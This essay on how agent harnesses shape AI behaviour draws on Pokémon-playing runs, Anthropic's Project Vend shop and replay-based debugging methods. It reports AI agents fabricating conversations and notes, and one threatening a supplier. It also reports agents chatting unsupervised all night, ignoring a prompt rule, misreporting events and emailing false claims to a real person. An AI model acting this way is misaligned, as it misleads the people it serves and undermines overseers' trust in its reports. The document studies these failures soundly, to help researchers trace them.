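| Leaving the whole job unchecked | Rich, with several agents | Responsibility is diffuse |
| Drifting off the task in conversation | Rich, with several agents | Each message prompts another |
| Blundering late in a task | Rich | Bare agents rarely get that far |
| Acting on a false note | Any with notes | The model rereads its own mistake |
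| Giving in to customers | Any with customers | The tendency comes largely from the model |

### Pokémon with and without a map

To finish the early Pokémon games, a player must walk through towns, caves and mazes, win eight badges from local champions, and then beat a series of strong opponents called the Elite Four. This takes a language model many thousands of decisions. In 2025, David Hershey of Anthropic publicly streamed Claude playing Pokémon Red, and an independent developer, Joel Zhang, streamed Gemini 2.5 Pro playing the nearly identical Pokémon Blue.

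Gemini had much more help. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, describes the harness in a passage reproduced in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026). The harness read information from the game's memory and overlaid some of it on the screenshot. It kept a text map of the areas the agent had explored and replaced the history with a summary every 100 turns. Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini criticised the agent's play and tried to point out its hallucinations. The agent could also call two other instances, one to find routes and one to solve boulder-pushing puzzles.

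Claude's harness was thinner but still included text from the game's memory, a knowledge base, a critic and a navigation tool, according to *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (Hu, 2026). The navigation tool could only move the character to a point already on the screen, so Claude still had to work out roughly where to go.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three badges in about 35,000 actions, and a later public run was still at three after more than 200,000. Gemini finished the game in about 106,500 actions on its first run and 36,801 on its second, according to Bradshaw's running notes in *Gemini 2.5 Pro just beat Pokémon Blue*. Bradshaw attributes most of the difference between the two models' results to the harness.

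Claude's run mainly showed that the model could hardly see the game. *Research Notes* (2025), by an anonymous researcher, reports the same problem in other models, based on runs of Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 in nearly the same harness. In the opening bedroom, the models usually headed straight for the bed or a plant, mistaking it for the staircase. To get around at all, they needed an overlay that coloured impassable squares red and passable ones cyan, and even then they sometimes tried to walk through red squares. Gemini saw only somewhat better than Claude.

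This weakness barely mattered in Gemini's stream. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) quotes Google's finding that the model struggled to use the raw pixels and played roughly as well without any picture. Its victory is therefore almost no evidence about its vision. The same weakness may have stalled Claude's public run. The anonymous researcher blames the stall on Claude's inability to distinguish a tree it had to cut down from the trees around it. By then Claude had got stuck in a cave called Mt. Moon, dug its way back to the entrance and started again more than 100 times.

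The thinner harness also showed how the model coped with being stuck. In one run, Claude deliberately let all its Pokémon faint, because the game then moves the player out of the cave. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* calls this one of Claude's more novel solutions. Claude then deleted its notes on Mt. Moon, wrongly believing it had got through. An agent with a good map would probably have done neither.

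Gemini's harness produced some failures that Claude's couldn't have. The stream continued after Gemini's first victory, and Gemini got lost in Mt. Moon, which it had crossed weeks before. Bradshaw's notes suggest that having already explored the cave was a handicap. The system prompt contained an instruction to explore, and the map, which had helped Gemini through the first time, no longer had any unexplored areas to draw it in the right direction.

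The anonymous researcher had similar trouble when adding parts one after another. A tool for labelling places on the map stopped the models from forgetting where a building was, but sometimes a model labelled bare ground as an entrance, and the label could distract it for hundreds of actions. A critic got the models out of many loops, but sometimes picked up a hallucination from the conversation and prolonged it. The researcher judged that the critic still helped more than it hurt. *Gemini 2.5* likewise attributes some of Gemini's fixations to its critic, and others to goals the agent had set itself.

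Gemini got further in the game than Claude, which gave it more opportunities to fail. In its second run, Gemini needed seven attempts to beat the Elite Four and the final champion, and it made some foolish mistakes on the way. Claude did not reach the Elite Four in 2025, so its runs show no failures there.

Zhang was in effect also part of the first run's harness. *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), the stream's information page, explains that Zhang was still developing the system and made occasional changes to improve the agent's general reasoning. Zhang denies giving specific hints, except one about a character the agent had to talk to twice, and describes the second run as fully autonomous. The second run was about three times as efficient, but it also used a newer version of Gemini and a more developed harness, so the comparison doesn't show which change was responsible.

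A production-grade harness can still lack the features a task needs. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) compared coding harnesses with one built for Pokémon Emerald, on the stretch of the game up to the first badge. In Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, agents often made false assumptions about their progress and lost track of what they were doing over thousands of decisions. In the Pokémon harness, all five models tested reached the badge, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 took anywhere from six and a half to almost 21 hours. Karten and colleagues credit long-term memory and detailed plans, but their harness also had a pathfinding program and subagents for battles and puzzles, which could account for much of the difference.

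In March 2026, researchers ran models with no harness beyond the raw calls. The models made practically no progress, and the researchers concluded that any progress required a harness.

### Finishing a game from screenshots

In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had beaten Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, using only screenshots. Its harness supplied no maps, navigation aids or information from the game's memory. According to Bradshaw, the model took just over 50 hours, compared with about 30 for an average person. GPT-5.5 had taken an hour longer on the same game with a heavily assisted harness, and Claude Opus 4.7 had taken 325 hours to finish Pokémon Red with a light harness.

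The poor vision of 2025 models was therefore a real but temporary weakness. A 2025 report that "language models can't navigate a two-dimensional world" would have been accurate about every model available then, but badly misleading about the models people use now. Findings from minimal harnesses are especially prone to becoming outdated because they tend to concern basic abilities that developers are working to improve. Fixes for model weaknesses become outdated too, as Rajasekaran found when Claude Opus 4.6 no longer needed to build one feature at a time.

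Some scaffolding may become more useful as models improve. The same announcement reports that access to memory files improved Fable 5's play in Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. Help with vision becomes redundant once a model can interpret images itself, but memory files may become more valuable because a better model writes better notes and makes better use of them.

Anthropic published no code, step count or cost, so Hu built a harness to match the description. On each turn, the model received one screenshot and its own notes. It could press buttons or rewrite the notes, and every 20 turns a summary replaced the history. In a single run, Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. This result supports Anthropic's claim for the first part of the game.

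Hu then read the model's reasoning and found that it included information the game had not yet revealed. At turn 78, the model wrote in its notes that it would have to collect Oak's Parcel, an item the game didn't mention until turn 219. Hu was using a Chinese translation of the game, but the model's notes referred to towns and characters by their English names. The model did this despite a capitalised rule in the prompt against relying on memorised knowledge of Pokémon games.

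The harness contained no map, but the model had learned something like a walkthrough in training, and simplifying the harness can't remove that knowledge. Hu tested this explanation by running the same model on Pokémon Crystal, which has a different map. The model failed three times to cross Route 29, an early stretch of the game, in 763 turns total. Hu concludes that the model's fluency depends on how well it remembers a game.

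That is plausible, but the game also restarted from the beginning several times during the Crystal run while the notes carried over, so the agent may have read about progress that no longer existed. The experiment should at least have included a run with empty notes. The other evidence for memorisation is much better, since Fable 5 couldn't have read the parcel's name off the screen.

Even this very small harness included a fix for an earlier failure. Its prompt warns the model to treat its notes as past guesses, because in an earlier run a small model wrote that all directions of movement failed and then trusted that note for more than 1,800 turns. We therefore can't tell from this run whether Fable 5 would have made the same mistake without the warning. The emulator probably also hid how slowly the model plays by pausing while it thought. Hu writes that the game never paused, but its clock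 advanced only about 19 minutes in nearly seven hours, and according to the prompt, the game moves only when the agent acts.

### A shop run from a notepad

Anthropic's Project Vend went in the other direction, from a thin harness to a rich one. In its first phase, in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, talk to customers on Slack and change prices. It also had an email tool for ordering stock and asking people to restock the fridge. The tool couldn't send real emails, and Andon Labs secretly played the wholesalers.

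Claudius lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It priced tungsten cubes without looking up what they cost and sold them at a loss. For a time it directed customers to a payment account it had made up. It let people talk it into discounts and gave some items away. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the staff discount, it announced a plan to end discount codes but was offering them again within days.

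Anthropic attributes many of these mistakes to a lack of scaffolding, such as better prompts and easier-to-use business tools. This is convincing for the cubes, since a look-up before each quote would have prevented most of the losses. It is less convincing for the soft drink, because Claudius had a search tool and could have found the price. The discounts may have returned because Claudius lost track of its plan, or because it remembered the plan and gave in anyway. Anthropic mentions both memory problems and an excessive willingness to please, and suspects the latter came from training the model as a helpful assistant.

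On 31 March 2025, Claudius made up a conversation with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed out that she didn't exist, it threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It recovered after noticing that it was April Fool's Day. In its notes, it described a meeting at which security told it that somebody had modified it to believe it was human as a joke.

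No such meeting took place. A false note usually makes an agent behave worse, but this one seems to have helped Claudius return to normal.

Anthropic doesn't know what set the episode off, but it mentions that the setup was partly deceptive. For instance, Claudius was using Slack while its instructions described the channel as email. An agent that finds its instructions don't match its surroundings may become more suspicious of the people it works with, which could explain the quarrel about Sarah, though not the claim about the blazer. One episode in one long run isn't enough to tell whether the thin harness, the model or bad luck caused it.

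### The shop gets records, procedures and a manager

For the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claudius received a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser, reminders and a tool for collecting payment in advance. Its inventory now always showed what it had paid for each item. Before answering a request for a new product, it had to research the price and delivery time. Anthropic also added a merchandise agent called Clothius and a manager agent called Seymour Cash. Seymour Cash set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions.

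| Phase one | Change to the harness | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Sold goods below cost | Purchase cost always visible | Loss-making weeks largely disappeared |
| Quoted low prices and quick delivery | Required research before a quote | Prices rose and delivery estimates lengthened |
| Gave discounts and free items | Manager must approve | Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled |

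This can't all be credited to the harness, because Anthropic also replaced the model, first with Claude Sonnet 4 and later with Sonnet 4.5. It improved the instructions and kept adjusting the setup throughout, so there was no clean break between the phases. The customers, Anthropic's own staff, had also begun to tire of pestering Claudius for deals after months of doing so. Either a newer model in the old harness or Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools might have made a profit.

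Still, some of the changes have an obvious mechanism. An agent that sees the purchase price next to the selling price has less need to remember it. Anthropic counts the required procedures among the most effective changes, which seems right because they directly address the habit of quoting first and checking later. But they also hide that habit, so good quotes in phase two don't show that Sonnet 4.5 would look up a price without being required to.

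Discounts fell sharply under Claudius's manager, Seymour Cash, but refunds and store credits, which cost the shop the whole sale, went up. Without the amounts, we can't tell whether the shop gave away less in total, so discounts alone are not enough to judge the manager's effect. Seymour Cash refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the manager may have done more harm than good, and points out that it ran on the same model as Claudius and shared its blind spots.

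Adding the manager also made a new kind of failure possible. Staff sometimes found in the morning that Claudius and Seymour Cash had been exchanging messages all night about "eternal transcendence". After one such session, which lasted almost 13 hours, they congratulated each other on an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents". Anthropic links this to a tendency it had already seen in conversations between Claude models. If that's right, the tendency came from the model, and the harness supplied a partner and a channel with nobody else in it. The shopkeeper in phase one had no other agent to talk to. Firmer prompting eventually stopped the chats, so anyone who saw only the final version of the shop would not have learned about them.

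Other failures involved requests that no procedure covered. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were enthusiastic until somebody told them a 1958 law forbids such deals. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also accepted an unsupported claim about a staff vote and announced that an employee named Mihir was now the chief executive.

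The vote to name a manager depended on the richer harness, because phase one had no such role. But an employee could have proposed the onion contract in phase one. It may have come later less because of the harness than because customers had grown bored with asking for discounts and were looking for new tricks.

### From the model to the agent

Both cases raise the question of how far findings about a model apply to agents built on it. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that behaviour need not carry over. They criticise a common kind of safety test in which the model reads a few sentences describing a situation and is asked what it would do. In one example, the model is a babysitter and has to choose between keeping the child safe and exposing it to something lethal. Anyone who draws conclusions about agents from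 such answers has to assume that they generalise to the same model in a harness.

They give four reasons to doubt this:

- An agent's input is long and cluttered. A questionnaire states the morally important fact, while an agent may have to notice it among emails, chat messages and files.
- An agent builds up its actions from many small steps, each of which may look harmless. A questionnaire usually offers a few ready-made options.
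- The agent's surroundings respond, and it adapts over many rounds.
- The harness shapes the reasoning itself by prompting for plans and returning stored memories.

As evidence, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite studies in which small changes in wording altered a model's answers, and others in which models refused harmful requests in conversation but carried them out as agents. GPT-5.5 did much the same inside the research harness STELLA in one test condition. They also cite a number puzzle on which a simple scaffold raised a model's success rate from about 7% to 74%, but that result concerns ability, and an agent can become far more able without becoming less honest. They call their evidence preliminary and the question open.

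They conclude that safety tests have to put agents in realistic situations. This clearly counts against questionnaires, but it counts less against minimal harnesses, since even a model in a ten-line loop has tools, a growing history and surroundings that respond. Still, they cite research in which changing the scaffold changed an agent's behaviour, and the same four differences exist in a weaker form between a minimal harness and Claude Code. The argument also applies to production-grade harnesses because, as they point out, other companies can put a model into any number of scaffolds that its developer doesn't control.

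Pokémon fits well with the argument that a tendency seen in one harness need not carry over to another. A test of Gemini's ability to read the screen would have predicted that it couldn't finish the game, but it finished twice. Project Vend fits less well, because the agent's eagerness to please apparently persisted through new tools, a manager and two changes of model, and took a different form when the harness blocked the old one.

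### Which harness is more informative?

Hu argues for minimal harnesses because tests with a thick harness measure the engineer and the model together, and measuring the model alone requires removing the engineer's help. Bradshaw has similarly argued that Pokémon is a good test of language models only if they can manage mostly without specialised tools.

The argument for a richer harness is that nobody deploys a bare model. A reply in Bradshaw's notes defends the changes to Gemini's harness by arguing that companies also employ developers who notice where an agent fails and add special handling. On this view, a weakness that any competent team would quickly fix doesn't matter much, and the failures worth knowing about are the ones that remain after such fixes.

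The Pokémon runs partly support the first position. The thinner harness exposed a weakness that Gemini's map concealed, and Fable 5's screenshots-only victory is much clearer evidence of better vision than another win with a map would have been. But saying that a bare harness shows "the model itself" overstates the case, because Fable 5 had memorised a walkthrough and even Hu's prompt contained lessons from earlier failures. A bare harness also shows mostly the first obstacle that the model can't get past. Claude saw so badly in 2025 that its stream provided hardly any evidence about how it would plan for the Elite Four, so observers needed a richer harness to find out.

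The second position is convincing about the shop's losses. Selling below cost was a striking failure in phase one, but a company that planned to use Claudius with a proper inventory system could reasonably have ignored it. The onion contract is a problem for this position because developers can add special handling only for problems they have seen or thought of, and an open-world run is bound to contain others. When one comes up, the agent has to rely on the model's own judgement, and a run in which the harness handled most decisions is poor preparation for that. Zhang's exception for the character whom Gemini had to talk to twice is a small example, since the harness didn't cover the case and a person had to step in.

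A company deciding whether to release a particular product will learn more from the production-grade harness, since that is the one its customers will use. Someone trying to explain a surprising result, or to predict what the same model will do in other software, also needs the minimal harness for comparison. Claudius's leniency towards customers was already obvious in phase one. In phase two, it was spread across refunds, store credits and a manager's approvals, where it would have been much easier to miss.

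## Designing a run whose surprises can be traced

Experimenters can answer many of the questions that earlier runs left open by restarting the agent from just before a surprise, with one thing changed, to see whether the surprise happens again. This only works if they saved the agent's state at the time, so they have to do most of the preparation before they know what the surprise will be.

### Before the run

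The experimenters first choose a harness. If their question is about the model, they use a minimal one that still allows the interesting actions. If it is about a product, they use the production-grade harness that customers will get and keep it at one version. Either way, it helps to prepare a second harness that can read the first one's notes, because somebody will probably want to continue the run in it. Storing the notes in plain text files makes this easy.

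Before the run, the experimenters should also write down what they expect. The mapping group might predict that its agent will tidy the documentation, post in a few forums and perhaps email some mapping organisations. It might put the chance of a message to a private person at 5%. Without such a list, people easily persuade themselves afterwards that they expected the email. They also overlook expected actions that didn't happen, such as when the agent goes three days without posting in any forum.

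To trace a surprise later, they will need:

- the exact input and output of every model call, including the system prompt and the descriptions of the tools
- every version of the agent's notes and summaries, and which call wrote it
- every tool call and its result, including calls that failed or that the harness refused
- the versions of the model and the harness, and the time of every change to either
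- every message from a person, and every pause or outage
- regular checkpoints from which the agent can continue

AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* provides much of what a researcher needs to trace a surprise. It contains about 1.14 million turns of computer use, most with screenshots, 165,000 memory entries, the chat, and a dated list of changes to the harness. But the public version leaves out the raw logs of model calls, so a researcher can see what an agent did and what it had stored, but not the exact prompt the model received before a given action. The Village's code isn't public either, so outsiders can't restart an agent from the record.

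### Reading what the model read

Tracing a surprising event starts with checking whether it happened. In Emergence World, the simulated town, Akkil and colleagues had a model search the logs for deception and compared its findings with the town's records of credits and actions. They could confirm only 17 of the 44 cases flagged in the mixed town and the Gemini town. Some of the supposed lies were truthful reports of real thefts. AI Digest likewise warns that agents misreport events, and that the dataset's daily summaries contain mistakes because the model that wrote them couldn't see the computer sessions.

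If the event is real, the next step is to read the full input to the call that produced it. It may contain a direct instruction, a stale note or a misleading error message. The mapping agent's input contains the line "cartographers contacted", which is an obvious possible cause.

A suspect line in the agent's input may not have caused the email, because the same line may have been in hundreds of earlier inputs without any email following. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can distinguish a cause from a coincidence by reading a finished transcript. They propose that anyone who blames an agent's history for its behaviour should restore a saved state, change only the history the agent sees, and let the run continue.

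The agent may also have made the decision before the step at which it acted. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) gives the example of a customer service agent that decides to issue an improper refund one step before issuing it. Shah's software reruns the agent from each step in turn, drawing a new action from the same model, to find the last step at which a new action still changes the outcome. Shah has so far validated the method only on small artificial examples with known causes.

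The least demanding test samples a single decision. The method in *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps the run's history fixed, edits the text that the model sees, and compares repeated samples of the model's next action with and without the edit. The mapping group could do this a hundred times in minutes, and nobody would receive an email because the group wouldn't execute the actions. But this test would miss a surprise that takes several steps to develop, which can only appear if the agent continues running.

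### Eighty continuations from hour 59

Suppose the mapping agent emails the cartographer at hour 60, and the group has a checkpoint from hour 59. It continues the run for two hours from there, 20 times in each of four harnesses. This takes 80 × 2 = 160 agent-hours, whereas 80 full runs up to the email would take 80 × 60 = 4,800. The continuations are also more informative per run, because they all start from a situation in which the email is likely. Before starting, the group decides to count any message that mentions an exchange that never took place, whoever receives it. The invented results are:

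| Harness from hour 59 onwards | Continuations with a false email |
|---|---|
| Original | 12 of 20 |
| New instructions for summarising | 11 of 20 |
| No daily reminder to follow up on contacts | 13 of 20 |
| Minimal loop with the same notes | 12 of 20 |

The first row is essential because it shows how often the email occurs when nothing changes. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a similar control, called a placebo. The benchmark measures whether a model can repair a failed run by replacing one action, and it subtracts the success rate when the agent repeats its original action and carries on. The study included 78 failures on tasks where the agent had failed at least two of three new attempts. In 16 of them, the agent succeeded in at least two of five restarts with no repair, so a useless repair would have been credited with those successes if there had been no control.

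Although the harness seems to make no difference to the false emails, this result doesn't show that the model would send them whatever the harness. Every variant loads the notes that the agent wrote during the first 59 hours, all in the original harness. The new summarising instructions can't restore information lost under the old ones on day one, and even the minimal loop starts with "cartographers contacted" in its input. The experiment tests only the harness's effect during the last two hours, and the damage may have happened two days earlier.

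There is good evidence that saved memory can carry behaviour over in this way. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran a world of 50 agents ten times and froze copies of every agent at scheduled checkpoints. Giving a copy another agent's accumulated memory moved its measured behaviour about 60% of the way towards that agent's, slightly further than swapping the two agents' persona prompts did. They didn't swap harnesses, but an effect this large could easily hide the difference between two harnesses in a short continuation.

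The group therefore needs a second round, in which it keeps the original harness and edits the notes. The email appears in 1 of 20 continuations when the notes contain an accurate line about the cartographers, and in 11 of 20 when an unrelated line is deleted instead. This round takes another 80 agent-hours, and the note is now clearly the main cause.

To find out where the note came from, the group looks through the saved versions and finds that the line first appeared in a summary at hour 20. It restores that moment and has the model write the summary 20 times under each set of instructions. The old instructions produce the false line 8 times and the new ones once. The group can then estimate how often a full run would contain the email:

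P(email) = P(false line) × P(email, given the false line) + P(accurate line) × P(email, given the accurate line)

The result is 27% for the old instructions (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.05) and about 8% for the new ones (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.05). The summarising instructions probably account for most of the emails, even though they appeared to have no effect in the first round.

The estimate assumes that the rates at hour 59 of this run also apply to other runs. They may not, since another agent might have abandoned its plan to write to cartographers by then. Some full runs with the new instructions would be a useful check. Real harnesses may also produce more than one bad summary. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) continued runs from individual points where a harness had compressed the history, and found that most compressions did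 little damage while a few did a lot. An experimenter who tested one summary at random would probably conclude that summaries are harmless.

Correcting a note can also fall short if the agent has already acted on it, because the corrected note may no longer match the agent's surroundings. For example, a corrected note saying that no cartographer has been contacted would be false if the sent-mail folder contained a message to one. In such cases, Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend going back to a point before the original mistake.

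### Changing the model

The group can now put a second model into the original harness, ideally from the start of the run, because a model that takes over at hour 59 inherits the first model's history. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through sequences of shopping, travel and search tasks while keeping the harness fixed. The new model tended to adopt the old one's habits. When shopping, Qwen3.5-27B normally mentioned the budget much more often than the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, but after inheriting the smaller model's history, it did so almost as rarely. Summarising the history reduced the effect, though it could also remove useful information.

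With results from both kinds of change, the group can usually tell the explanations apart:

| | Second model does it too | Second model doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Stops when one harness part changes | That part of the harness | An interaction |
| Continues whichever part changes | Something the two models and all the harnesses share | The first model |

If full runs with the second model are too expensive, the group can test it separately at hour 20 and hour 59. Suppose it sends the email in 11 of 20 continuations when it is given the false note, but never writes that note itself in 20 attempts under the old instructions. Then either model can be misled by the note, but only the first model tends to write it, and that model rarely does so under the new instructions. The surprise therefore comes from an interaction between the first model and the old summarising instructions. Switching models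 only at hour 59 would have wrongly suggested that the second model has the same problem.

In the lower left cell, which is easy to forget, the cause may be the wording of the goal, saved notes that nobody edited, or the environment. For instance, Cloos and colleagues traced the Eko agents' high mid-jump throws to a rule in the simulator's code. Codex had added the rule while writing the code, although the researchers' instructions hadn't specified it, and no comparison of agents would have revealed that.

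### Checkpoints that leave something out

An agent restored from a checkpoint may differ from the original in ways that are hard to see. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a fixed program in place of a model, in an environment where tools failed at random. They restored 24 saved states and compared each continuation with the original run. At a 5% failure rate, 9 of the 24 differed, and at a 20% rate, 20 differed. Copies restored from the same state always matched one another, so comparing only the copies would have missed the problem. The checkpoint had left out the random number generator's current position. When they saved that too, all the differences disappeared.

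Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found similar gaps when they re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. Only 42 matched the original on every check, but 68 did when Liu and Lu reset the random number generator before each step. Most of the mismatches were trivial differences in login token text, and only four runs were known to end with different data. In one run, however, two reconstructions that passed every check held different login tokens, so after the same logout command only one could still add to a playlist.

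To measure how often a surprise occurs, experimenters need the restored agent to have the same chance of producing it as the original agent had. They don't need an exact copy of the original run, and they couldn't get one from most commercial models anyway because, as Shah points out, the outputs can vary even at the lowest randomness setting. If the unchanged continuations never reproduce the surprise, it may have been rare or the checkpoint may be incomplete. Experimenters can't interpret the other variants until they know which.

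Several recent systems make complete checkpoints more practical:

- *SPROUT* (2026) saves the whole file system after each turn, together with the matching text that the model has seen. It bans background programs, so everything that lasts from one turn to the next is on disk.
- *DeltaBox* (2026) also captures running programs, and can start many copies from one checkpoint within milliseconds.
- *Planarian* (2026) covers affected data in remote services as well. When it restores an earlier state, it leaves the agent's own history in place, so that the agent can learn from failed attempts. That is useful for recovering from mistakes but wrong for tracing them, because the mapping agent would remember having sent the email.

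Platforms for open-ended runs have some of these features too. Clawblox, the engine behind the Eko island, records the world at every tick and can pause and resume both worlds and agents. Alisch and colleagues tested only copies of their agents, outside the running world, so their questions couldn't affect what happened next. Emergence World logs every action and memory write, and Akkil and colleagues published the prompts, settings and logs. But they warn that nobody can repeat the runs exactly once the companies withdraw the model versions used in them. A group that expects to need replays a year later is therefore safer with an open-weight model, because it can keep a copy.

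### Reporting along a ladder of harnesses

A surprise in one harness is more useful to other people if they know how it changes as the harness gets richer. Kang and colleagues, who had agents select training data, propose that studies of autonomous data research should report the strength of the scaffold and measures of how the agent worked, as well as the final score. They tested five conditions with Claude Code:

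| Condition | Rounds with a new kind of rule | Rounds justified by evidence | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open prompt | 27% | 57% | 33.7 |
| Optional list of strategies | 43% | 51% | 33.8 |
| Optional research papers | 38% | 70% | 33.6 |
| Must cite evidence for each change | 34% | 91% | 32.9 |
| Must adapt a published method | 67% | 100% | 34.0 |

The average scores are all within about one point of each other, so reporting only those scores would have hidden most of the scaffolds' effects. Requiring evidence made the agent justify far more of its changes, yet it tried new kinds of rule less often than with the optional list. The conditions therefore don't form a single scale of strength, and a label such as "heavy scaffold" isn't enough to predict behaviour.

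Surprises would be easier to trace in a series of runs that adds one part at a time, for example starting with a bare loop, then adding notes, then a planning step, then a second agent as a checker. The run in which a behaviour first appears suggests where to look, although the newest part may only matter in combination with an earlier one.

### Changes to the harness during a run

Long experiments rarely keep the same harness throughout. The AI Village changed its prompts, tools, memory and list of agents while it ran, and AI Digest recommends reading the list of changes before drawing conclusions about behaviour over time. Viewers could also write to the agents until August 2025, according to Binksmith, and some helped them or sent them on random quests. The Village used to run for four hours a day, but a later FAQ from AI Village gives eight. A chart of messages per day would show a jump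 when the hours increased, even if the agents' habits stayed the same.

Some changes affect only certain models. Binksmith reports that the Gemini agents get extra reminders to look up an element's position before clicking it and never to make two tool calls at once. These are sensible fixes for repeated mistakes, but if Gemini agents now click more carefully than others, the reminders may be the reason.

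A dated list of changes helps rule out explanations, but it can't separate a change's effects from those of everything else that happened that week. A better approach would be to give the new version of the harness to a random half of the agents first, or to copy the agents at a checkpoint and run both versions side by side. Even then, the full effect may take a while to appear, because the agents still have notes from the old harness.

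Experimenters can avoid accidental changes by fixing versions in advance. Cloos and colleagues used Claude Code 2.1.116 for all their Claude runs and specified the exact model identifiers. If a fault forces a change during a run, it is cleanest to save a checkpoint and treat the rest of the run as a new condition.

### Real websites and real people

A checkpoint can't return the cartographer to hour 59. Once she has read the email, she may reply, complain or ignore the next one. Websites change their prices and layouts, login tokens expire, and search results on the day of the replay may include pages that the agent published. Shah's software excludes real tools with side effects for this reason. Even where a repeat is technically possible, running 20 continuations could send 20 strange emails to people who never agreed to take part.

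Experimenters can replay recorded replies and web pages as long as the agent repeats its original actions. If it writes a different email, they have no recorded reply to use. A model can play the recipient, but it may be more patient or more gullible than a real person, and the agent may recognise the simulation. Short continuations reduce the problem because they end before many replies are due.

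Emergence World offers a compromise for information that agents only read. Its towns normally have internet access and receive live weather and news, but experimenters can switch these off to make runs repeatable. For actions that affect other people, the safest method is to restore the exact input and sample the model's next action without carrying it out. These samples can show how often the agent would write to the cartographer and whether the false note causes it to, but not what it would do after she replied.
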